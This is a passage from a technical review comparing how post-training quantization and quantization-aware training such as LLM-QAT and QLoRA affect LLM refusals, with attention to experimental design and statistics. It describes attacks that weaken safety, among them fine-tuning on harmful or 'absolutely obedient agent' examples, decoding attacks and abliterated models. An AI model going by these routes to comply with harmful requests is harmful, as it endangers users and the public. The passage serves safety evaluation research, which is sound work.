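The quantized copy then trains by distillation, with the full-precision model as teacher. At each position in the text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the copy learns to assign the same ones. The loss is the cross-entropy

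L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ꜀ p_teacher(c | Xᵢ) · log p_copy(c | Xᵢ),

where i runs over n samples and c over the vocabulary. A copy trained this way gets no credit for learning anything new. It does best by reproducing the original model.

LLM-QAT rounds the weights and activations, and can also round the key-value cache. It doesn't clip outliers. When Liu and colleagues tried clipping them, perplexity rose above 10,000 early in training, and further training could hardly lower it.

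Their comparison of training texts, all on a LLaMA-7B with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, is the most useful part of the paper for the safety question:

| Training text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not quantized | 10.7 | 66.2% |
| None (round-to-nearest) | 20.0 | 58.9% |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 5.5 | 58.1% |
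| C4 (web pages) | 11.3 | 61.5% |
| Self-generated, most likely token only | 11.4 | 60.6% |
| Self-generated, mixed sampling | 10.8 | 63.1% |

After training on Wikipedia, the copy predicted Wikipedia far better than the original did, but it did slightly worse on the common-sense tests than a copy with no further training. The training target also affected the score. On self-generated text, distillation from the teacher's probabilities scored 63.1%, and training on the generated tokens themselves scored 62.4%. Training the distilled copy to match the teacher's hidden layers as well lowered its score to 34.9%.

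LLM-QAT's advantage also depends on which values are rounded. With 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit cache, the 30-billion-weight LLaMA averaged 69.9% accuracy under LLM-QAT and 42.5% under the better of two post-training methods. With only the weights at 4 bits, as in most safety studies, it averaged 70.1% under LLM-QAT and 70.3% under GPTQ, so LLM-QAT gave no accuracy gain at this size that could offset a loss of safety.

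Liu and colleagues tested only pretrained models, which had not been trained to refuse, and left instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained models to future work. Distillation should in principle help preserve refusals, because the teacher refuses. But text that starts from a random token will rarely contain a harmful request, so the quantized model would get little training in matching the teacher's responses to such requests.

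### The data that safety researchers substituted

Chen and colleagues applied LLM-QAT to two chat models, but not with text that the models had written. They used three small assisting datasets. The harmless one had ten conversations sampled from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary dialogues. Another paired ten harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of such requests, with harmful replies. The third contained no openly toxic text, but its examples taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". Ten conversations is one ten-thousandth of the number of samples in the original method. (For an experiment on repairing quantized models, the paper names a much larger UltraChat collection, so the size may have varied between experiments.)

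The training target may have changed too. Under the original distillation, ten harmful dialogues should do limited damage, because the quantized copy would learn to match the full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost always refuses such requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, the 4-bit LLM-QAT variant of that model fulfilled about 17% of harmful requests after training on the harmless data and more than 70% after training on the harmful data. The most likely explanation is that the variant learned to reproduce the written replies instead of the full-precision model's probabilities. The procedure would then be ordinary fine-tuning with fake quantization switched on, and its results would be weak evidence about LLM-QAT as Liu and colleagues designed it.

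### QLoRA step by step

Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning, which trains every weight, needs more than 780 GB of memory for a 65-billion-weight model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced this to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. Their aim was to fine-tune with less memory, not to produce a more accurate low-bit copy of the model.

QLoRA first rounds the trained model's weights to NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat). Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would leave some of the 16 codes almost unused. NF4 spaces its values so that each covers about the same number of weights, which puts the values closer together near zero. Each block of 64 weights shares a scale, and storing that scale in 32 bits would add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA also quantizes the scales to 8 bits, with a second, 32-bit scale for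 every 256 blocks, which reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight.

QLoRA keeps the 4-bit weights frozen and adds a LoRA adapter to each layer. The adapter is a pair of small 16-bit matrices, A and B. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's total.

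In the forward pass, the software converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, giving a matrix Ŵ, and computes

y = Ŵx + BAx,

leaving out a constant that scales the second term. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the plain 4-bit model.

In the backward pass, only A and B receive updates. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = Bᵀgxᵀ.

Neither formula contains the derivative of a rounding function, because QLoRA never rounds the parameters it trains. Gradients pass through Ŵ to reach earlier layers, but Ŵ is a fixed matrix, so QLoRA doesn't need the STE.

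The adapter can correct only some of the damage from rounding W, because the error W − Ŵ usually has full rank, while BA has rank at most 16 in this example. Training also makes these corrections only where they lower the loss on the training text. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant called LoftQ, which sets the adapter's starting values from the largest components of W − Ŵ, so the adapter partly corrects the error before training begins.

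### Separate and merged adapters

After training, a user can keep the adapter in its own file and compute Ŵx + BAx each time the model runs. This is the same calculation as in training, so the user gets the model that training produced. The base weights stay in memory at 4 bits, and Dettmers and colleagues' 7-billion-weight chat model runs in 5 GB. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) claims that QLoRA brings no benefit at this stage, because the software must convert the base back to high precision before adding the adapter. That claim is too strong, because the conversion takes time but does not remove the memory saving.

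Some users want a single 4-bit file instead, so they merge the adapter into the weights and round again. The result can be a different model. The table uses the uniform format with s = 0.1, because its arithmetic is easier to follow than that of NF4:

| Original weight | Frozen 4-bit base | Adapter's change | Adapter kept separate | Merged into the base, rounded again | Merged into the original, then rounded |
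|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | +0.03 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.34 | 0.3 | +0.06 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.27 | −0.3 | +0.04 | −0.26 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The frozen base weights are already at allowed values. If the second rounding uses the same values, any change smaller than half a step disappears, and larger changes round to a whole number of steps. If all of an adapter's changes were below half a step, rounding would erase both the new skill and any harm to refusals. Merging into the original 16-bit weights avoids this loss but creates a mismatch, because the adapter learned to work with the rounded base.

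In practice, the second rounding often uses new scales or a different algorithm, so the outcome is less clear-cut. Even so, a safety score measured on QLoRA with the adapter kept separate may not hold for the merged 4-bit model.

QA-LoRA avoids the second rounding by restricting the adapter to making the same change to every weight in a group. The software can then add that change to the group's stored offset and leave the 4-bit integers unchanged. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) uses this difference to separate methods that only make training more efficient from those that produce a merged, quantized model ready for use.

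### Whether QLoRA is quantization-aware training

Researchers disagree about whether QLoRA is quantization-aware training or post-training quantization. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* discusses it as a form of quantization-aware training that retrains only a few parameters, and Chen and colleagues classify it as "QAT w. LoRA FT". *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* puts it among methods based on post-training quantization, because rounding comes before fine-tuning. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, presents 4-bit QLoRA under post-training quantization in the abstract but lists it as quantization-aware training a page later.

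QLoRA is arguably quantization-aware because the loss includes the effects of the rounded weights, so the adapter can learn to offset them. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched 16-bit fine-tuning on their benchmarks despite starting from a less precise base model, which is some evidence that the adapter does learn this.

The argument against counting QLoRA as quantization-aware training is that its 4-bit weights come from ordinary post-training quantization and never change, while the weights that do change are never rounded. PyTorch's combination of quantization-aware training with LoRA also freezes the base and trains only adapters, but it keeps the base in high precision and applies fake quantization to both, because the user will eventually merge them into one low-bit model. Rounding the parts separately only approximates rounding their sum, but the adapters are still trained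 under simulated low precision. PyTorch reports that adding LoRA makes quantization-aware training 1.89 times as fast and cuts its memory use by 36.1%.

For a study of safety, the stronger case is against counting QLoRA as quantization-aware training. Removing a QLoRA adapter restores an ordinary post-training quantized model, with its refusals as they were before fine-tuning. Any difference in safety between the model with the adapter and the model without it therefore comes from the training. LLM-QAT doesn't allow this separation, because training and rounding have shaped the same weights. Le's experiment also suggests that fine-tuning can cause most of the harm without quantization. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 89.4% of harmful requests at full precision and 83.7% when the base model was quantized with GPTQ.

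### What "QAT" means in the safety studies

The first version of the paper by Kharinaev and colleagues tested only post-training methods and left quantization-aware training to later work. The later audit of 66 variants covers both, and Le lists its two quantization-aware methods as the straight-through estimator (STE) and QLoRA. "STE" is an incomplete description of a training method because it specifies how to compute a gradient through rounding, but not which text to train on or what the model should learn from it.

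The label therefore covers at least three procedures in these studies. PyTorch's combined method, which none of them tested, is included for comparison:

| Procedure | What training changes | Is the trained part rounded during training? | Training target | Safety studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the STE | All weights | Yes | Any | Kharinaev and colleagues, later version |
| LLM-QAT | All weights | Yes | The original model's probabilities on text it wrote | Chen and colleagues, with other text |
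| QLoRA | 16-bit adapters | No | Usually the replies in a chosen dataset | Chen and colleagues; Kharinaev and colleagues, later version; Le, with a GPTQ base |
| QAT with LoRA | Adapters | Yes | Usually the replies in a chosen dataset | None |

All of these procedures train the model on text other than the examples that taught it to refuse. This is true even of LLM-QAT, which uses text the model generated itself. A safety score for any of them therefore measures the combined effect of low precision and further training, and the same method can give a very different score with different training text.

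## What a fair comparison must hold constant

Quantization-aware training exposes a model to new text and plain post-training quantization does not, so a fair comparison also needs a model that had the same training at full precision.

### Five conditions

Call the original model W and the training text D. A complete experiment gives the same harmful requests to five models. The attack success rates in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic:

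| Model | Trained on D? | Quantized? | ASR (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model W | No | No | 2% |
| PTQ of W | No | Yes | 4% |
| W fine-tuned on D in full precision | Yes | No | 15% |
| PTQ of the fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| QAT of W on D | Yes | Yes | 16% |

Quantization-aware training raises the ASR by 14 points here, from 2% to 16%. The fine-tuned model makes it possible to split that change:

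QAT − original = (fine-tuned − original) + (QAT − fine-tuned)
14 = 13 + 1

The 13 points are the data effect, which the text would have caused at full precision too. The remaining point is the quantization effect.

A researcher who left out the two fine-tuned models would report that quantization-aware training is 12 points worse than post-training quantization (16% against 4%). Quantization-aware training is 2 points better than post-training quantization after the same fine-tuning (16% against 18%).

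Both statements are true, and which one matters depends on the user. Someone who only wants a smaller copy of a chat model doesn't need D. The 12 points are a real loss for that user, whatever caused them, and plain post-training quantization is the safer choice. A hospital that needs a model trained on its own notes must either fine-tune first and round afterward or simulate the rounding during training. Most of the data effect will occur either way, so the 2-point difference is the relevant one.

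### What the split can hide

The fine-tuned control should differ from the quantization-aware variant only in the rounding. It needs the same examples, training target and number of training steps, and if the variant is QLoRA, the control should train adapters of the same size. It is easy to change two of these at once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning on two datasets of different sizes for the same number of passes also changes the number of training steps, so either the data or the number of steps could explain a difference in safety.

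Simulated rounding may also make a model learn less from D. The model could then keep more of its refusals because the training changed it less, and the quantization effect would come out negative. Le's result has this pattern, since the fine-tuned model fulfilled fewer harmful requests with a GPTQ base than at full precision. Researchers can check for this by comparing how well both models learned the task that D teaches.

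LLM-QAT, as Liu and colleagues designed it, is a special case. Its target is the original model's own probabilities, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the copy's raw score for token c is

p_copy(c) − p_teacher(c).

A full-precision copy starts out identical to the teacher, so the distillation gradient is zero and training leaves the weights at W. The data effect is therefore zero, and it is fair to compare LLM-QAT directly with plain post-training quantization. The choice of text can still affect refusals, but only by changing how well training corrects rounding errors.

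Chen and colleagues provide enough figures for a real split, though only for harmful training text. These are their results after training on ten harmful examples:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned, full precision | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2% | 52.9% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3% | 61.3% |
| Data effect | +49.7 | +33.1 |
| Quantization effect, LLM-QAT | +21.2 | +10.6 |
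| Quantization effect, QLoRA | +35.3 | +19.0 |

The data effect is larger in all four cases, but the quantization effect is also substantial. The size of each effect depends on the amount of harmful text. With 100 examples, Llama's data effect grows to 80.0 points and LLM-QAT's quantization effect shrinks to 13.5, partly because no rate can exceed 100%. Chen and colleagues did not report results for post-training quantization of the fine-tuned models with AWQ or GPTQ. For harmless text, which most users would train on, they give no full-precision fine-tuned figure, so nobody can separate the two effects using their data.

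Fraser and colleagues isolated the effect of the training text. They loaded Llama-3.2-1B in 4 bits and trained LoRA adapters on two collections of ordinary questions, using either the answers supplied in the collections or answers the model had generated. The questions, the quantization and the adapter method stayed the same. Training on the supplied answers made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on its own answers left it only slightly less safe than the original after enough training. So in this small model, most of the damage came from the training text rather than the 4-bit base or the adapters.

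### Settings to match

**Bit width.** The label "4-bit" is not precise enough because it can leave out adapter memory. QLoRA adds 16-bit adapters to its 4-bit base, and Chen and colleagues list a rank of 128 among their fine-tuning settings. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of that rank holds 2 × 128 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers add one bit per weight, so a QLoRA variant with a separate adapter uses about 5 bits per weight. A fair comparison would give the post-training method the same memory.

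**Decoding settings.** Every variant should use the same temperature, sampling rules and length limit. Chen and colleagues' main AWQ figures are not comparable with those for the other methods, because they come from a decoding attack that was used only on AWQ. Researchers cannot correct for such a mismatch afterward by subtracting a fixed amount. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models but did not noticeably change that of their Mistral models.

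Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies either. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. A fair comparison should keep these conditions the same too. The change of software in Kadadekar's comparison is a problem for this reason.

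A fair comparison must hold the system prompt constant, because this standing instruction, placed before the user's request, can change how readily a model complies. Chen and colleagues used one system prompt that told models trained on openly harmful examples to always carry out instructions, and another that demanded absolute obedience from models trained on the "absolutely obedient agent" examples. Methods can still be compared within each dataset, but a difference in results between the two datasets could come from the training text or from the system prompt used in testing.

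The test should also exclude any prompts used in training. Chen and colleagues took ten training examples from AdvBench, a set of 520 instructions, and also tested on it. If those ten stayed in the test, memorising them could raise the ASR by as much as 1.9 percentage points.

A fair comparison must use the same judge for every variant, but that may not be enough, because the judge's errors can affect some variants more than others. Kadadekar found that Claude Sonnet 4 judged harmful content wrapped in disclaimers more strictly than Gemma 3 12B did. If the text used in quantization-aware training teaches a model to answer briefly, without disclaimers, a lenient judge might excuse harmful replies from the post-training variant, which still adds disclaimers, but count those from the quantization-aware variant. People should check a separate sample of labels for each variant.

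A badly quantized model may fail to fulfil harmful requests only because it can't answer anything coherently. Suppose one variant replies coherently to all of 100 harmful requests and fulfils 20, while another produces gibberish for 50 and fulfils 10 of the other 50. The second has half the attack success rate, but both fulfil 20% of the requests they answer coherently. At 2 or 3 bits, this could make post-training quantization look safer than it is, since quantization-aware training usually keeps more of a model's abilities. Scoring by phrase matching has the opposite bias, because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, including gibberish.

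Kharinaev and colleagues avoid both biases by counting errors as a separate category. Their judge first checked whether a reply was coherent, relevant and free of repetition, and labelled it an error if it failed any check. Excluding errors from their human ratings raises the unsafe share for the 2-bit Llama-3.1-8B only from 13.5% to 14.4%, but the change would be large for a model whose replies were mostly errors.

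### How large a difference has to be

Even with every setting matched, a test on a limited number of prompts leaves some uncertainty. If a variant's true ASR is p and the test has n independent prompts, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. For two variants tested on separate sets of prompts, the variances add. With p = 0.17 and n = 520, the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 520) = 0.046,

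or about plus or minus 4.6 percentage points.

The invented 12-point gap between quantization-aware training and plain post-training quantization is well outside this margin, but the 2-point gap after fine-tuning is well inside it. A real gap in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on Llama-2-7B-Chat is also well inside it, with an ASR of 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ and 16.9% for 4-bit LLM-QAT. On 520 prompts, that is a difference of about three replies, which is too small to show which method is safer.

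#### Comparing the variants prompt by prompt

The margin of 4.6 points is too wide if both variants received the same prompts, as they normally do. Some requests are harder to refuse than others for both variants, so the margin should depend on how often the two disagree. If the quantization-aware variant fulfils b requests that the other refuses, and refuses c requests that the other fulfils, the difference in ASR is (b − c)/n. When the true difference is zero, its standard error is √(d/n), where d is the share of prompts on which they disagree.

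Treating the samples as independent assumes that the disagreement rate d is 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 28%. Two copies of one model may disagree much less often. If they disagree on 10% of prompts, the margin on 520 prompts falls to 2.7 points. Kübler and colleagues give an example with a score near 50% and disagreement on 10% of questions, in which ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

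They recommend a version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the disagreements and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The original statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two variants disagree on 52 of 520 prompts, with b = 36 and c = 16. The ASRs differ by 3.8 points, which the 4.6-point margin would dismiss as noise. The statistic is 400/52 = 7.7, so the paired test detects the difference. With b = 31 and c = 21, the gap is 1.9 points and the statistic is only 1.9, so even the paired test can't settle a gap of the size in the invented example. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 960 paired prompts at this rate of disagreement, compared with about 2,700 in each of two independent samples.

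Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they ask whether a compressed model got worse than its original. A test comparing two quantization methods should be two-sided, since either method could be less safe. Kübler and colleagues also advise dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, because these use compute without adding information about the difference. A safety test could likewise drop requests that every variant refuses, but the resulting attack success rate would not be an absolute measure of safety.

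Averaging several replies per prompt also gives a steadier score, particularly at higher temperatures. Larsen estimates that judging each prompt by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of them. Outcomes changed between runs at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

#### Repeating the training

A paired test can establish that one file is safer than another, but not that one training method is safer, because the same method can produce different models from the same data when the random seed changes. The seed determines choices such as the order of the examples, which affect the final weights.

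Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one dataset, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of that range came from random sampling of the replies, but a 9-point gap between runs of one method could reverse the ranking of two methods. Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the variation between seeds. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run has a standard error of 3 points from this source alone, and the average of five runs has a standard error of 1.3 points.

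The five-condition design makes the repeats more efficient. For each seed, a researcher can fine-tune W in full precision, quantize the result, and run quantization-aware training with the same examples in the same order. Comparing the two quantized models within each seed removes some of the variation they share. Plain post-training quantization also needs repeats, but they take far less compute. A new calibration sample, or a new random rotation in QuIP#, produces different rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments suggest that these errors can shift a small model's ASR by several points in either direction.

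## Two studies that tested both, and why they disagree

Two research groups have compared the safety effects of post-training quantization and quantization-aware training, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Kharinaev and colleagues found that quantization-aware training produced less safe models. Chen and colleagues concluded that it generally preserves more safety, as long as the training text is harmless.

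The two studies disagree less than they seem to. QLoRA did badly in both, and they differ over the other method that each group counted as quantization-aware training. Chen and colleagues' conclusion also relies on a score for AWQ that they measured under harsher conditions than the other methods' scores.

### 66 variants and 1,067 hard questions

The February 2025 version of Kharinaev and colleagues' paper covers only post-training methods. The June revision covers 66 quantized variants and four benchmarks, and it adds QLoRA and training with the straight-through estimator (STE) to four post-training methods. According to the revision's abstract, both kinds of quantization can weaken safety, and the QLoRA and STE variants were less safe than the post-training ones. The abstract gives no rates for the QLoRA and STE variants and does not describe their training text, so it doesn't show how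 much of the loss came from the rounding and how much from the text.

The February results are still useful here, because they show how much the ranking of post-training methods changes from one model to another.

Kharinaev and colleagues built their test set, OpenSafetyMini, from XSafety, an existing set with 2,800 English prompts on 14 kinds of risk. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o ten times to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a model would be to refuse it on ethical grounds, and they discarded prompts that averaged below 50. They then removed poorly written questions by hand, which left 1,067.

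The harder set is much better at detecting missing refusals. The abliterated Llama-3.1-8B, which has largely stopped refusing, scored 10.4 points below the original on XSafety and 29.8 points below it on OpenSafetyMini. However, the filter removed requests that GPT-4o expected models to answer, and quantization may change how a model handles some of those too.

This table gives the safety ratios, with Google's Gemma 2 27B as the judge:

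| Variant | Llama-3.1-8B, XSafety | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenSafetyMini | Mistral-7B, XSafety | Mistral-7B, OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.2% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 89.3% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 91.5% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 85.1% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

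AWQ and QUIK rank in opposite order on the two models. On the hard questions, QUIK preserved all of Llama's safety, while AWQ lost 3.6 points. On Mistral, AWQ lost 1.7 points and QUIK lost 8.4. With 1,067 questions, the 95% margin for a difference between two variants is about 2.4 points at Llama's safety level and 3.4 at Mistral's, even if we treat the samples as independent. The gaps between AWQ and QUIK are larger, at nearly 4 and nearly 7 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal. But each result comes from a single build, and Kaya's experiments suggest that another build could score differently.

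Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK helped Llama because it keeps the most influential weights in higher precision, and those weights may store some of Llama's safety training. They describe Mistral-7B as unaligned, so it had less safety training to preserve. That could explain why QUIK didn't help Mistral, but not why it did so much worse than AWQ.

Incoherent replies may be a simpler explanation for some of the safety Mistral lost with QUIK, which apparently made the model worse in general. HotPotQA, a benchmark unrelated to refusals, tests whether a model can answer factual questions by combining several passages. Mistral's answers contained the correct fact 71.8% of the time at full precision, 70.8% with AWQ and 51.9% with QUIK.

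In some cases, the method also mattered more than the number of bits. Llama was safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QuIP#. The safest and least safe 4-bit variants of Llama differed by almost 9 points. If a study compares only one post-training method with quantization-aware training, the choice of method could therefore shift the result by that much.

#### What the human raters added

The five linguists rated four versions of Llama: the original, the abliterated model, 4-bit QUIK and 2-bit QuIP#. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They confirmed the result for QUIK, rating 90.8% of its replies safe against 90.6% for the original.

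Human raters judged 2-bit QuIP# more harshly than the automatic judge did. They put its safety ratio 11.8 points below the original model's, while the judge put it 8.8 points below. The judge agreed with people 92% of the time overall, but it understated the loss in this variant, which was the most damaged. If it also understated the losses in the QLoRA or STE variants, their true losses would be larger than the automatic scores indicate.

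#### A second-hand report about the size of the loss

Le reports that the STE and QLoRA variants in the revision were sometimes less safe than uncensored models. Le gives no figure, and the claim is not in the revision's abstract. If the comparison was with the abliterated Llama on OpenSafetyMini, some trained variants must have scored below 63.3%, a loss of about 30 points. No post-training variant of Llama in the table above lost more than 8.8 points.

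A loss that large would be hard to explain by 4-bit rounding alone. It would look more like the effect of fine-tuning. In Le's own experiment, fine-tuning with harmful examples took Llama-2-7B-Chat above 80% compliance, with or without quantization.

### Four methods and three kinds of training text

Chen and colleagues chose AWQ and AQLM to represent post-training quantization, and LLM-QAT and QLoRA to represent quantization-aware training. They applied each method to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 8 and 4 bits. They trained the three methods that involve training on the three small assisting datasets described earlier: harmless conversations, examples that teach obedience without openly toxic content, and harmful requests with harmful replies.

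These are the attack success rates at 4 bits. The originals scored 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

| Model | Method | Counted as | Harmless text | Obedience examples | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AWQ | PTQ | 42.4% (altered decoding) | – | – |
| | AQLM | PTQ | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| | LLM-QAT | QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| | QLoRA | QAT | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
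| Gemma-7B-Instruct | AWQ | PTQ | 17.9% (altered decoding) | – | – |
| | AQLM | PTQ | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| | LLM-QAT | QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| | QLoRA | QAT | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

The dashes are there because Chen and colleagues treat AWQ as using no assisting dataset, so they repeat one score for it under all three headings. But AWQ does use sample text to choose its scaling factors. Harmful sample text would probably have done little damage, since AWQ only rescales and rounds weights, but the study didn't test this.

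AQLM's results are more surprising because it normally trains the quantized model to match the original. The original almost never complies, so training on ten harmful dialogues should not have produced a rate of 77.4% for Llama. Chen and colleagues probably trained the AQLM variants on the replies written in those dialogues, as they seem to have done with LLM-QAT.

If so, the study's division between post-training quantization and quantization-aware training doesn't separate untrained models from trained ones. AWQ is the only one of the four methods that left the model untrained.

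#### Whether the averages support the verdict

Chen and colleagues' conclusion applies to harmless text, so it should appear in that column. Averaging the two methods on each side gives this:

| | PTQ average | QAT average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 20.7% | 27.8% |

Quantization-aware training does better in one of the four comparisons, by less than a point. On Gemma it is 7 to 8 points worse. The paper describes QLoRA as the method with the most severe loss of safety, which is hard to reconcile with a general conclusion in favour of quantization-aware training.

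Chen and colleagues explain their conclusion by saying that quantization-aware training adjusts the weights during quantization and so compensates for information lost to rounding. This is true of accuracy on the training text, but it gives no particular reason to expect refusals to recover when that text contains no refusals.

### How AWQ came to score 42.4%

The one comparison that favours quantization-aware training depends on AWQ's 42.4% for 4-bit Llama. Chen and colleagues measured AWQ under a decoding attack, which changes how the software picks each token but not the model's weights. They varied the temperature, top-k (which allows only the k most likely tokens) and top-p (which allows only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p).

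They also ran the original models under the same attack, so the effect of AWQ can be read off directly:

| Setting | Llama, original | Llama, 4-bit AWQ | Gemma, original | Gemma, 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
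| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 10.4% | 17.9% |

The 42.4% comes from the last row, where the unquantized Llama already scores 25.1%, so AWQ adds 17.3 points. Comparing the 42.4% with the original model's 0.3% under normal decoding gives a difference of 42.1 points, but that includes the 24.8 points added by the attack. For both models, the main results table also uses AWQ's highest score out of the six settings.

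One of the paper's appendix tables repeats the mismatch. It lists rates of 0.3% for the 16-bit Llama, 42.4% for the 4-bit version and 39.1% for the 8-bit version, to show that a second scoring tool, the HarmBench classifier, gives nearly the same results (0.3%, 41.5% and 38.9%). This agreement supports the scoring, but someone who read only that table would conclude that 8-bit quantization alone makes a model that refuses almost everything comply four times in ten.

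#### An odd jump in the unquantized model

The original Llama's score under the attack is itself hard to explain. Chen and colleagues give the model's default settings as temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6. Raising top-p from 0.6 to 0.7 allows slightly more varied tokens, which should not be enough to raise the attack success rate from 0.3% to 25.1%.

The number of attempts may be the reason. The appendix describes a procedure that generates 49 replies to each request under different settings, after which GPT-4 selects the highest-scoring reply. If a high score means a more harmful reply, the model fails whenever any of the 49 is harmful. A model that complies 0.3% of the time on each attempt, independently, would comply at least once in 49 attempts with probability

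1 − 0.997⁴⁹ ≈ 0.14.

With a 1% chance per attempt, the figure would be 39%. Repetition could therefore produce much of the jump without any real change in the model. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't explain how the 49 replies relate to the six settings in the table.

The system prompts also differed. AWQ models received standard system prompts, which the appendix says were designed to produce safe replies. Models trained on harmless or openly harmful text received a prompt telling them to always execute the user's instructions. That difference should have made AWQ look safer, while the decoding attack made it look less safe. The published figures don't show how far the two errors offset each other.

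### The same methods under default decoding

Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment on bit width, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and harmless text. They state that they used the model's default decoding settings in this part of the paper. The AWQ scores support that, since they are far below the lowest score under the six altered settings (30.3% at 4 bits and 29.2% at 8 bits). The 8-bit and 4-bit scores for the other three methods match the main results.

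| Method | Counted as | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | PTQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| AQLM | PTQ | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT | QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA | QAT | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |

This is the paper's closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, and it doesn't support the verdict. At 4 bits, AWQ, AQLM and LLM-QAT are within 1.6 points of each other, and QLoRA is about 24 points worse than any of them. Replacing AWQ's score from the attack with its default score lowers the post-training average from 30.5% to 18.0%, while the average for quantization-aware training stays at 29.6%.

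LLM-QAT has the lowest rate at 4, 3 and 2 bits, but it never leads AWQ by more than 4.1 points. With 520 prompts, the margin of error at 3 bits is about 5.4 points. At 8 bits, AWQ leads by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4. This is the only gap between the two that exceeds its margin of error, though barely, and it favours post-training quantization. Each number seems to come from a single trained model, so a new random seed could easily change the order.

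The margins are rough because the number of test prompts is uncertain. AdvBench has 520 instructions, but no whole number of replies out of 520 gives 17.4% or the original model's 0.3%. Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different set of prompts for some of the scores.

#### High losses at 8 bits

The losses are also suspiciously large. AWQ at 8 bits raises Llama's attack success rate from 0.3% to 10.5%, and the paper reports 19.2% for LLM.int8(), a popular 8-bit method. In Kaya and Kadadekar's tests on other models, the scores of 8-bit variants changed by no more than about 3 points.

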